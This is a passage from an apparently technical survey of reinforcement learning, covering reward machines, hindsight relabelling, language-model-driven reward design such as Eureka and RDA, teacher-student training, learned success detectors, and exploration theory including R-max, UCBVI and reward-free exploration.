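Access to the reward function can also help a learner when the dynamics are hidden. Suppose a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office, and a reward machine records whether the robot has the coffee. The robot walks into the office without coffee and receives no reward. If the learner can read the machine, it can work out that the same step would have earned the full reward with coffee in hand, and learn from that case too.

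For each step in the environment, methods that use *counterfactual experiences* compute the reward and next memory state that the reward machine would have produced from every memory state. With five memory states, the learner gets five experiences from each step. These experiences are accurate because the machine's memory doesn't affect where the robot's movements take it. The learner needs the reward's code and a way to detect events such as "reached the office", but not transition probabilities.

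Partial knowledge of the dynamics can reduce the work further. *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (Corazza, Partovi Aria et al., 2024) studies a robot that may bring either coffee or soda to an office. The coffee machine fails 10% of the time, which reduces the reward from 1 to 0.1, while soda always earns 1. Soda looks better based on the reward machine alone, but it is behind a one-way door, and the only way from there to the office is through a flower pot that the robot must not knock over.

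The designer states this fact in temporal logic, and the program combines it with the reward machine. It then computes the highest and lowest rewards still possible from each memory state. If both are zero, the robot's later actions can't change its reward, so the program ends the episode. Here, that happens as soon as the robot picks up the soda. Corazza and colleagues prove that the learner still converges to an optimal policy if the stated facts are true. In their case studies, it needed significantly fewer steps than a learner that used the reward machine alone. Adding true but irrelevant facts, which made the machine five times larger, did not remove this advantage.

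*Hindsight relabelling* applies a similar idea to tasks with many possible goals. If a robot tries to push a block to one place but the block ends up in another, the learner stores the attempt again as though the second place had been the goal. The failed attempt then becomes a successful example of reaching a different goal. The method needs a reward function that the learner can evaluate for any goal.

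*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) demonstrated the gain on a task in which the agent had to set a row of switches to a given pattern, flipping one at a time. The reward depended only on whether the whole pattern was right. An ordinary learner could manage up to 13 switches, and adding relabelling raised that to 50, which have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns.

Relabelling can mislead the learner when outcomes are random, because it chooses the new goal after seeing what happened. Suppose a robot's throws land at random in one of ten bins. If it relabels every throw with the bin the ball reached, all its records for bin 4 are successes, although a throw aimed at that bin succeeds only one time in ten. Keeping some attempts under their original goals reduces the error. Counterfactual experiences for reward machines avoid it, because the learner considers every memory state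 whatever the outcome.

When no one can supply a readable reward, the learner may try to reconstruct one. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) train a network to infer both the reward machine and the events it responds to from recorded observations and rewards. The agent then uses the inferred memory state to choose actions. In small navigation tasks, these agents generally earned more reward than agents that used an ordinary recurrent network as memory. The advantage was greatest in tasks with things to avoid, where each violation brought an immediate penalty and so gave the network frequent evidence about the rules. The researchers still specified the number of kinds of event, which a learner in a new environment would not know.

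## Writing and measuring rewards from a simulator's internal state

Reward machines and relabelling both need code that can tell when a robot has reached the office or a block has reached its target. In a simulator, such code is easy to write. A physics engine has to store the exact position and velocity of every object in order to compute the next state, and it also works out the forces wherever two objects touch. A reward function can read all these numbers as variables. For a robot arm that should open a drawer, a designer could write

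$$r = -(\text{distance from gripper to handle}) + 10 \times (\text{drawer opening}) - 0.01 \times (\text{contact force})$$

On a real robot, the same formula would need a vision system that locates the handle, a sensor on the drawer and a force sensor in the gripper.

The simulator supplies the drawer's current position, so the designer can write this reward without knowing the transition function, which determines how friction and the arm's motors will move the drawer next. But a reward written without that knowledge can produce unwanted behaviour even if every term is exact. For example, if the drawer sticks badly enough, the penalty for pulling hard can exceed the reward for opening it.

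### Tuning rewards by hand

Designers usually choose a reward's terms and weights by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and change the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that 92% of 24 experts they surveyed had designed their latest reward this way. They then ran experiments to find out how this method goes wrong.

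The test environment is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. The task score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function for this grid consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

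Thirty people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The researchers knew the dynamics, so they could use value iteration to find the best policy for each submitted reward and check that policy's task score. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% still did when the two were in opposite corners.

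One participant gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns a little under 0.5 per step. By a rough calculation, an agent that alternates between water and food earns about 0.6 per step if the two are three steps apart, but only about 0.4 if they are nine steps apart, because it spends more time walking. In the larger layout, the best policy for this reward is therefore to keep drinking and never eat.

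The four numbers rank the four situations sensibly, and 83% of participants described choosing their rewards by ranking situations in this way. But the agent maximises a sum over time, so the time it spends in each situation also matters. Only 30% of participants mentioned this.

Booth and colleagues also found that people fit their rewards too closely to one learning algorithm. They used three standard algorithms to retest every reward that each participant had tried. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of these algorithms.

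A larger experiment trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by task score. The rankings at discount factors of 0.8 and 0.99 were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 means identical order). One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with it spent about 94,000 steps without hunger during training at a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 at 0.99.

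These findings come from a single small environment, and real projects may go better or worse. Every algorithm available in that environment could learn directly from the task score, so nobody needed a specially designed reward, but 97% of the participants still added shaping.

### Eureka: automating the trial and error

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed the cycle of writing, training and revising to a program. Many later systems follow the same steps:

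1. The program gives a large language model, originally GPT-4, a description of the task and parts of the environment's code.
2. The model writes 16 reward functions independently of one another.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with each reward that runs without errors, and the program measures each policy's task score.
4. The program keeps the best reward and lists how the value of each of its terms, and the task score, changed during training.
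5. The model reads this list and writes 16 new versions of the best reward.

A search lasts five rounds, so it tries up to 80 rewards. Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each environment. The list of term values matters because the task score alone doesn't show which part of a reward to change. For example, if a penalty for fast spinning stays at the same value throughout training, the learner is probably not responding to it, and the model can rescale or replace it.

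Eureka shows the language model only part of the simulator's code. A script removes any existing reward code and extracts the parts that define the state and action variables. This keeps the prompt short and leaves out the simulator's internals, so the same prompt should work with other simulators. The prompt includes variables for the fingertips' positions and the object's spin, but not the code that computes collisions. Most of the model's information about the dynamics comes from the training results.

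Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards matched or beat those of the expert task designers on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in another, or 83% overall. The average improvement, normalised to the human results, was 52%. With a curriculum of easier stages, a simulated five-fingered hand also learned to spin a pen.

The human rewards had an advantage in the comparison because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for them. Eureka also had an advantage, because it could measure the task score after every attempt and keep the reward that scored highest. Eureka therefore reduces the work of finding a training reward, but someone still has to supply a task score that a program can compute.

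### Which parts of the search help

Researchers have since proposed many variations on Eureka, usually testing each with its own models, tasks and training budgets. In October 2026, a team from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh published *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which implements 14 of these methods in one program and compares six of them on equal terms. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates, except for CARD, which uses fewer resources and trains one candidate at a time.

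The 21 tasks came from four collections. Meta-World has a robot arm handle objects, Gym MuJoCo has simple bodies run or swim, Assistax has a robot care for a patient, and HumanoidBench has a humanoid walk and crawl. In each, a program computes the task score from the simulator state, based on facts such as whether a drawer has opened or how fast a body moves forward.

The strongest published method was REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards and recombines them instead of revising a single best reward. It led on every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. RDA chooses among rewards by using a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to assess frames of the trained policy. None of the other methods consistently outperformed the rest.

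The researchers then switched on 30 design choices, one at a time, in up to three of the methods. They used nine tasks with five runs each, and measured each effect relative to the usual spread of scores on the task. Only four choices clearly helped:

- testing the version of the policy, out of those saved during training, that earned the most under its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
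- ranking rewards by whether the policy completed the task
- letting the model see the last four turns of the search

Supplying the environment's source code, like most of the 30 choices, showed no clear benefit. A modest benefit could have gone undetected, because there were only nine tasks and results varied widely among them.

This result provides little evidence about whether a reward writer needs to know the simulator's variables. In the methods compared, the alternative to the full source is a Python outline of the environment, which REvolve uses and which still lists what the model can use. The benchmarks are also public, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may have seen information about the tasks in training.

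Reading a simulator's source code is different from computing a reward from its state. Every reward in the comparison was a Python function that received the state's exact values at each step, regardless of how much source code the language model had read. The experiment is therefore evidence about how much code the reward's author should see, but it does not show that rewards computed from a robot's own sensors would work as well.

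The value of repeated feedback also varied. Eureka was limited to 16 candidate rewards for each of ten Meta-World tasks. On seven tasks, it did equally well whether it used all 16 in a single round or revised its rewards over several. On the other three, including inserting a peg and opening a drawer, a single round did worst. The researchers suspect that later rounds mainly adjust the weights of existing terms.

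They also measured how far the rewards were from the benchmarks' own, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. On Meta-World, rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD had a distance of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Further rounds did not bring them closer, and the closer rewards did not produce better policies. Quite different rewards can apparently teach the same task.

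Starting from RDA, the team tried 24 combinations of design choices on four Meta-World tasks. The best combination, ERA-U, added five choices to RDA. A second version, ERA-S, ranked candidates by the benchmark's own reward instead of the video judge's rating. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second among all methods, even after the team excluded the tasks it had used during development.

### Choosing what the agent observes

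A reward can use variables the agent never sees. Suppose an agent gets a reward for bringing a key closer to the matching door. If its observations don't reveal which door matches, the agent may learn little even from a perfectly computed reward.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) describes LIMEN, a system that searches for the observations and the reward together. LIMEN starts from the simulator's raw state and a measure of whether an episode succeeded. A language model writes two programs, one that turns the state into the agent's observations and another that computes the reward. LIMEN trains agents with each pair and saves the best pairs of different sizes and complexity, so that the search doesn't settle on one design too early. After 30 attempts, it returns the best pair.

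Jaswal and colleagues compared this with searches that could change only the reward or only the observations. They trained ten new agents on the best result of each search. Two of their five tasks show opposite problems:

| Task | Search over both | Reward only | Observations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put one object next to another in a grid | 99% | 19% | 99% |
| Follow a moving point with a robot arm | 45% | 70% | 0% |

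In the grid task, the standard observation lists the squares around the agent but doesn't directly give the relation between the two objects. Once a program computed that relation, a reward for completion alone was enough. In a harder grid task with several rooms, searching for both an observation program and a reward reached 85%, while searching for a reward alone reached 1%.

The arm's raw observations already contained the information the agent needed, but an agent rewarded only for successful episodes had nothing to learn from. Changing the observations as well as the reward made the result worse. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the search produced observations that were too complicated, and suggest penalizing their size. Even for their easiest task, the language model once chose 174 numbers as the agent's input.

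The search also changed the structure of rewards. One task required a four-legged robot to stay near its starting point while being pushed. An early reward counted position only when the robot was upright, so a robot that had not yet learned to stand got no guidance about where to go. A later version removed that condition and made other changes, and success rose from 32% to 55%.

Feedback was essential on the two-object task. When the model wrote 30 pairs of programs without seeing any results, agents succeeded 2.1% of the time on average, while the search found a pair with 97% success in its own tests. The tasks were new, and the two programs had to work together, which may explain why feedback mattered more than on most Meta-World tasks.

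All of this assumes the agent can use the simulator state as input. A robot in a kitchen cannot look up the exact position of an object behind a cupboard door, so an observation program that relies on that position won't run there.

### Teachers that see the state and students that use sensors

*Teacher-student training* lets designers use the simulator state during training without needing it afterwards. A teacher policy first learns in simulation, where its reward and observations both use exact state variables. A student policy then learns to copy the teacher's actions using sensor readings that a real robot would have, which doesn't require a reward.

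Field, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Touch*, used this method for a four-fingered robot hand that turns an object in its fingers, with the palm facing up or down. They built on Eureka, but their simulator had more than 70 variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's original examples. With Eureka's prompt, none of the five language models they tested wrote a reward that produced even a fifth of a rotation per episode.

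Field and colleagues solved the problem with two changes to the prompt. They listed every variable's name and type in a template for the reward function. They also had the model set the sizes of the bonus for success and the penalty for dropping the object relative to the other terms, whereas Eureka had added a bonus of fixed size. All five models needed the adjustable bonus and penalty, and three also needed the list of variables.

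With both changes, the best policy from every model made more than five rotations per episode in simulation, compared with 4.9 for a policy trained on a reward that experts had tuned by hand. The generated rewards were also much simpler. The best used 5 to 12 variables, while the experts' reward used 66.

The teacher could observe the object's exact position and velocity. The student received only joint positions, joint velocities and signals from touch sensors in the fingertips. It learned by minimising the squared difference between its actions and the teacher's. Field and colleagues then ran the students on a real hand with ten household objects. Each trial lasted 30 seconds, or less if the hand failed.

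| Source of the teacher's reward | Rotations per trial | Seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

In simulation, the policy trained on the experts' reward held objects longer than the other policies did. The ranking reversed on the real hand, whose touch sensors respond more smoothly than the simulator's rigid ones.

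A student can copy its teacher only as far as its sensors allow. Suppose the teacher moves a finger one centimetre left when the object slips one way and one centimetre right when it slips the other way. If the student can't tell the two cases apart and they are equally common, staying still gives the smallest average squared error, even though it is wrong in both cases. Touch sensors help with this task because they detect slips and contacts that joint positions alone may not reveal.

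The students could act without the simulator state, but the researchers still had to judge the results. Testing on the real hand required a lot of human work, such as putting dropped objects back. To keep learning from its own experience, the hand would also need a way to compute a reward from its sensors.

### Learned success detectors and event labels

The most direct replacement for a simulator's success variable is a *success detector*, a classifier trained on examples to recognize which observations count as success. Even a small error rate can cause problems when the detector runs at every step. If it wrongly classifies 1% of frames as successes, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in a 500-step episode is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

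Requiring ten positive frames in a row would almost eliminate random errors of this kind, but it would not help if a particular pose fools the detector every time. A reinforcement learner that happens to reach such a pose will receive reward for it and learn to return to it.

A detector for a whole task also needs examples of that task being completed. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a network to recognise simple events, such as "the red box is lifted" or "the drawer is open". The network labels these events in place of code that reads the simulator state, and a reward machine combines them into a task.

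They tested the method on a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. The training data was 350 recordings of a person steering the robot through simple actions, each involving at most one box. One test task was to pick up the red, blue and green boxes in that order, so the data contained no example of success.

The robot nevertheless learned to complete this task every time. The individual events were familiar, and the reward machine specified their order. In another task, the robot had to find and lift the green box, which could be in a closed drawer, and it succeeded 61% of the time.

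For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a network on the same recordings to predict the reward for each whole task directly. Agents that learned from this network failed all three robot tasks. They earned high predicted rewards but low true ones, so they had found behaviour that exploited errors in the network's predictions.

The event labels alone were not enough either, because a robot that moves at random almost never lifts a box. The method therefore also learns from the recordings to estimate how close the robot is to making each event true or false. It uses the higher of the two estimates for "A or B" and the lower for "A and B". Without these estimates, the robot failed every task.

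The rule for "and" can be badly wrong. For example, a gripper between two boxes may be close to lifting either one, but it can never lift both at once. Because the method adds its estimates as potential-based shaping, such a mistake can slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best. A wrong event label is more serious because it changes the task reward. If the network labels a box as lifted when the gripper only covers it, the agent can earn the reward without lifting anything.

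The experiments also took place entirely in simulation, where a hand-written function labelled the recordings. For a real robot, people or another program would have to label the recordings.

### Judging behaviour from video

A vision-language model can assess a new task without any labelled recordings of it. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, which uses such a model to choose and revise rewards. The model first splits an instruction into subtasks. After each policy has trained, the model examines video of it, scores each subtask between 0 and 1 and explains the score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and prompts the model to correct the problems it found.

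In one test, a humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid got the package there by kicking or throwing it. RDA's first attempts were also wrong because the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso. The judge gave the subtask of placing both hands on the package a score of 0.5 and described the leaning. The next version of the reward gave points for moving the package only while both hands touched it.

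The robot was already delivering the package reliably in the early rounds, so the task score could not have shown that anything was wrong. Its rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search, while Eureka's reached 0.28. Averaged over four humanoid tasks, RDA was better at following instructions and Eureka somewhat better at completing the task:

| | RDA | Eureka |
|---|---|---|
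| Following the instruction | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Completing the task | 0.42 | 0.52 |

On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the two methods were much closer. In tests on one task of each kind, examining the video accounted for most of RDA's gain in following instructions, while splitting the instruction into subtasks mainly helped the robot complete the task.

These ratings need some caution because a vision-language model produced them. GPT-5 guided the search and GPT-4.1 rated the results, and two models from the same company may miss the same things. The search may therefore find policies that GPT-4.1 rates higher but that don't follow the instruction more closely.

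Besides training in the simulator, RDA relies on its state to judge the robot's behaviour and compute rewards. The judge's feedback on the robot's weak grip cited a contact value of 0.14, which the reward code had computed from the simulator state. The revised reward also read each hand's contact from that state. On a real humanoid without touch sensors in its hands, the judge would have only the picture, and the reward code would lack the contact values it needs to compute the new reward.

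### What video and task scores miss

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested how much a viewer can tell from video. Two of its researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies, without knowing which method had produced them, and rated how fully each policy completed its task. The table compares their ratings with the benchmarks' own scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the raters and the benchmark ranked the clips in the same order.

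| Collection | Average human rating | Average benchmark score | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

On Meta-World, viewers could see whether a drawer was open, and the two measures mostly agreed. On Assistax, the viewers were too generous. They saw the robot reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but often could not tell whether the tool touched the right place.

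They also couldn't see force. One policy for scratching a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The force was available in the simulator, and a single line of code could have checked it. The standard reward included terms for contact force, but they were too weak to prevent this. A separate Assistax reward, meant to reflect patients' preferences, gave the policy a poor score.

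The researchers suspect that a vision-language model will also be unreliable where people can't judge from video. They compared Claude Opus 5's ratings with the benchmark scores on the same clips. For poor policies, the model's ratings were about as close to the scores as people's were. For the best policies, the model's average error nearly doubled to about 0.42, while people's stayed near 0.23. If that pattern holds, a search that relies on the model's ratings will be least reliable when choosing between a good policy and a better one. The model also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people had to spot these clips and film them again.

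A partial remedy is to show the judge relevant numbers, such as the speed when the task is about speed, along with the pictures. ERA-U does this and ranked above every earlier method, but it differs from RDA in four other ways. On real hardware, the remedy works only for quantities the robot's sensors can measure.

On HumanoidBench, the viewers disagreed with the benchmark for a different reason. The standard reward for walking multiplies scores for an upright posture, a forward speed near one metre per second and low effort. Nine of the 67 learned policies in the sample earned more than 75% of the standard reward for walking or crawling, but the viewers judged all nine unnatural. Many of the policies flailed their limbs.

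To rule out an accident of training, the researchers wrote simple control programs by hand. These programs hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place, and they earned about as much reward as the learned policies. The rewards had access to exact measurements of the robot's whole body but didn't require it to move the way a person walks or crawls, a problem that is obvious from the video.

A designer could add a reward term for the direction the robot faces, and another for each strange gait that turns up. Asking people to rate how natural a movement looks would cover more cases, but these ratings are less consistent than ratings of whether the task was completed. The two viewers' rankings had a correlation of 0.83 for task completion and 0.54 for naturalness. The viewers were confident in judging the humanoid, which almost always looked wrong to them, but much less sure what natural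 movement means for a robot arm.

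## Exploration when the dynamics are unknown

A learner can't determine from the reward alone which actions will earn it, even if the reward is well written and measured exactly. A program that knows both the transition probabilities and the reward can work this out by value iteration, without acting in the environment. A learner that lacks either one has to *explore*, which means taking some actions to find out what they do. These trials take time, and on a real robot they can break things.

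### Four cases and a lock

The earlier task of twenty correct choices in a row is like a lock with two buttons. At each step, the correct button advances the lock and the wrong one ends the episode. The only reward is 1, for opening the lock.

Random presses open the lock once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. When a press ends the episode, the other button must be right at that step, so a learner that remembers its failures fails at most 20 times, and about ten times on average. A planner given the lock's rules opens it on the first attempt.

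What a learner has to explore depends on which half of the problem it already knows:

| | Reward known | Reward unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Dynamics known** | Nothing, since the best policy is a matter of computation | What each action earns, with the route to each state planned in advance |
| **Dynamics unknown** | Where actions lead, as far as this affects the reward | Where actions lead and what they earn |

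Suppose any press in the lock might give a reward. A learner that knows the right buttons still has to press each wrong one to see its reward, and each of those presses ends an episode. Trying all 20 wrong buttons and then opening the lock takes 21 episodes. A learner that knows neither the dynamics nor the reward also needs 21, provided it never repeats a wrong press, because each press reveals both where the button leads and what reward it gives.

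Knowing the dynamics saves a learner more trials when outcomes are random, since estimating a probability takes many trials but reading off a fixed reward takes only one. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, note that learning the reward is typically not the statistical obstacle. A learner that has tried every important action often enough to learn its effects has also seen its rewards. Much of the theory therefore assumes a known reward and unknown dynamics.

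### Why random exploration is slow

Many practical algorithms explore by adding randomness to the policy that currently looks best. Until the first success in the lock, this is no better than pressing buttons at random.

If all its estimates start at 0, Q-learning learns nothing from failed episodes. A wrong press earns 0, so its estimate stays at 0. A right press also earns 0 and leads to a state whose estimates are 0, so its estimate doesn't change either. A thousand failures provide plenty of data on which presses end the episode, but Q-learning stores only values, which are all still 0.

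If the estimates start at 1 instead, and there is no discounting, a wrong press lowers its own estimate while a right press leaves its estimate at 1. A learner that always chooses the action with the higher estimate then never repeats a mistake, so it opens the lock after at most 20 failures. The only change is that it assumes an untested action is as good as possible until experience shows otherwise, which researchers call *optimism in the face of uncertainty*.

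### R-max

For years optimism was a useful trick without a general justification. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, supplied one with an algorithm that works as follows:

1. The program builds a model of the environment with one extra, imaginary state in which every action earns the highest possible reward forever. At first, every action in every real state leads there.
2. It computes the best plan of T steps in this model and follows it.
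3. It records where each action leads. Once it has tried an action in a state a set number of times, it marks the pair as known and replaces the imaginary transition with the observed frequencies.
4. It then computes a new plan.

The proof has two cases, depending on whether the program's plan is likely to reach an unknown pair. If it is unlikely to, the model is nearly accurate about everything the program will meet. The model overestimates the value of everything else, so no other plan can be much better than the current one. If the plan is likely to reach an unknown pair, the program gains data about that pair. Each pair needs only a fixed number of trials, so the second case can occur only a limited number of times.

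Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with high probability, R-max gets within a chosen error of the best average reward that a policy can reliably earn within T steps. The time it needs is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, T and the inverse of the error. An extra step in the lock therefore adds a moderate amount of work for R-max but doubles the work of a random player.

The guarantee can still require an impractical number of trials. For rewards of at most 1, a state-action pair counts as known after about (4NT/ε)³ trials, where N is the number of states. With 20 states, a 20-step horizon and ε = 0.1, that is about four trillion trials of each action in each state. One trial is enough in the lock because outcomes are certain, but the proof has to cover any transition probabilities.

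Optimism also leads a learner to try every harmful action it hasn't tried yet. Brafman and Tennenholtz accept this as unavoidable, since a learner without prior knowledge can't tell that an action is good without comparing it with the others. They conclude that such a learner can learn to behave well only in states it can visit many times. The lock resets after each mistake, but a robot that falls down a staircase may not be able to try again.

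### Confidence bonuses and regret

R-max treats a pair as completely unknown until its last required trial and then trusts the estimates fully. Later algorithms reduce their optimism gradually. The best-known is UCBVI, from Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. Before each episode of H steps, it estimates the transition probabilities P̂ from its counts. It then works backwards from the last step, giving each action the value

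$$Q(s,a) = \min\Big\{H,\;\; r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') + b(s,a)\Big\}$$

Here V(s′) is the highest value of any action in the next state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed H, and an untested action gets the value H. The program takes the highest-valued action in each state for one episode, adds the new transitions to its counts and repeats.

The term b is the *exploration bonus*. In the simpler of two versions, it equals 7HL/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state and L is a slowly growing logarithm. Quadrupling the number of trials therefore roughly halves the bonus. The bonus is large enough that, with high probability, Q is never below the true optimal value. The loss in an episode is then at most roughly the sum of the bonuses along the way, so losses shrink as the counts grow.

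*Regret* measures the total loss over K episodes:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\,V^*(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\,\big]$$

V* is the value of the best policy and π_k is the policy in episode k. In the lock, if a learner plays a fixed sequence of buttons in an episode and fails, its regret rises by 1. The learner that remembers its failures therefore has a regret of at most 20, however long it plays, while a random player's regret grows by nearly 1 per episode.

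The second version of the bonus uses the variance of the estimated next-state values. If all of an action's outcomes are worth about the same, the learner needs few trials to judge it. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), this refinement removes a factor of √H from the regret bound. UCBVI's regret is then on the order of √(HSAT) for S states, A actions and T total steps, which is the best any algorithm can achieve, up to logarithmic factors.

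This match holds only after at least H³S³A steps. For 20 states, 2 actions and 20-step episodes, that means 6.4 million episodes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, removed the waiting period. Their algorithm's regret is on the order of

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\; HK\big\}$$

from the first episode onwards. The second term is the most anyone could lose. The first has one more factor of H than UCBVI's bound, inside the root, because here the transition probabilities may differ at each step of an episode, so there is H times as much to learn.

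In the same small environment, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average loss is 5.7 of a possible 20 points per episode over 10,000 episodes, and 0.57 over a million. Getting within ε of the best policy takes about SAH³/ε² episodes, or 320,000 when ε is one point.

The constants matter in practice. For a million steps and a 10% chance of failure, L is about 21 in this environment. UCBVI's published bonus alone then exceeds the cap of 20 until the learner has tried an action about 22,500 times in the same state, and until then the algorithm assigns that action the same value as one it has never tried.

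In *Thompson sampling*, the learner keeps a probability distribution over possible environments. Before each episode, it draws one environment at random from this distribution and follows the best policy for it. Actions with uncertain effects look good in some draws, so the learner sometimes tries them even without an exploration bonus.

### What a queryable simulator saves

With a queryable simulator, the simplest method draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities and runs value iteration on the estimates. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the number of samples it needs is on the order of

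$$\frac{N}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

N is the number of state-action pairs, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. Each factor has its own source:

- **N** appears because samples of one action reveal nothing about another, so every pair needs its own.
- **1/ε²** is the usual price of averaging, where half the error takes four times the samples.
- **log(N/δ)** makes all the estimates accurate at once, since one bad estimate among thousands could mislead the planner.
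- **1/(1−γ)³** reflects how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.99 it is one million.

A rough calculation gives a fourth power in the last factor. The value of the next state can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so n samples estimate its average to within about 1/((1−γ)√n). The same error recurs over about 1/(1−γ) steps, so the total error is about 1/((1−γ)²√n). Setting this equal to ε gives n = 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²).

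But next-state values can't vary by the maximum amount at every step. The discounted variances of the individual steps add up to the variance of the whole return, which is at most 1/(1−γ)². Spread over 1/(1−γ) steps, this gives a typical variance of 1/(1−γ) per step. The total error is then about 1/((1−γ)^1.5 √n), so the number of samples needed for a given error grows with the third power of 1/(1−γ) instead of the fourth.

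The 2013 result for policies covered only small errors. With 10,000 states and γ = 0.99, it applied to errors up to about 0.1, ignoring a constant factor, on returns of up to 100. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved the same bound for errors of any size. They also report gaps in the 2013 proof that no method can do better, and they give a new proof for methods that fix the number of queries per pair in advance. For methods that choose each query based on earlier answers, the known lower bounds have log(1/δ) in place of log(N/δ), so these methods may be able to use slightly fewer queries.

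Mehta, Paria and colleagues (2021), in *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2003 bound on the data needed by a learner confined to episodes. It grows with the square of the number of states, whereas the bound for a learner that can query any state grows linearly. UCBVI and its successors have since closed that gap, and Zhang and colleagues point out that even a queryable simulator could not improve on the order of their own bound. States that every policy rarely reaches have little effect on the return from the start, so a learner in episodes needs accurate estimates only for states it can reach often.

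Simulator queries still have advantages that this worst-case comparison leaves out. In the lock, 20 queries reveal all the right buttons, while a learner that must start over after each failure may press 210 buttons before its first success. The simulator bound also guarantees a good policy from every state, while the bound for episodes guarantees one only from the starting state. Trying a wrong action in a simulator also causes no damage.

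A learner can save more data by choosing which states and actions to query. Mehta and colleagues were motivated by simulators of fusion plasma, where computing 200 milliseconds of plasma behaviour can take an hour. Their method keeps a probabilistic model of the dynamics, samples several plausible versions of the dynamics from it, and computes the path the best policy would take in each. It then queries the state and action whose outcome should most reduce uncertainty about the best policy's path. On five control tasks, it learned good policies with up to 5 to 1,000 times less data than other model-based methods, and with 1,000 to 100,000 times less than model-free ones.

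The method uses a known reward to determine which parts of the environment it can ignore, so it can't work without one. Mehta and colleagues note that methods that seek novelty spend time in regions that a learner that knows the reward could quickly rule out.

### Exploring before the reward exists

Sometimes the reward is not yet final when the learner explores. Designers often revise their rewards, and a learner that explored for the first version may lack the data it needs for the second. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) gives this as a reason to explore without any reward.

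Jin and colleagues divide the work into two phases. In the first, the learner acts for a number of episodes and records only states and actions. In the second, it receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from the recorded data, without acting again. The data must be good enough for any reward function, even one that an opponent chooses after seeing the data.

For each state and each step of the episode, their algorithm sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and runs a standard optimistic learner to maximize it. This produces a collection of policies that together reach every state that can be reached with reasonable probability. The algorithm then collects data by following policies drawn at random from this collection, taking random actions at the target states. It uses the data to estimate the transition probabilities, which any planner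 can then use to find a policy for any reward.

It does little to learn about states that are very hard to reach. If the best policy for reaching a state gets there once in a million episodes, even a large reward there adds almost nothing to the expected return.

The number of episodes needed is on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² for small ε, ignoring logarithms, and Jin and colleagues prove that every method needs at least about H²S²A/ε². When the learner knows the reward in advance, the number grows with S instead of S², so not knowing the reward multiplies the episodes needed by about the number of states.

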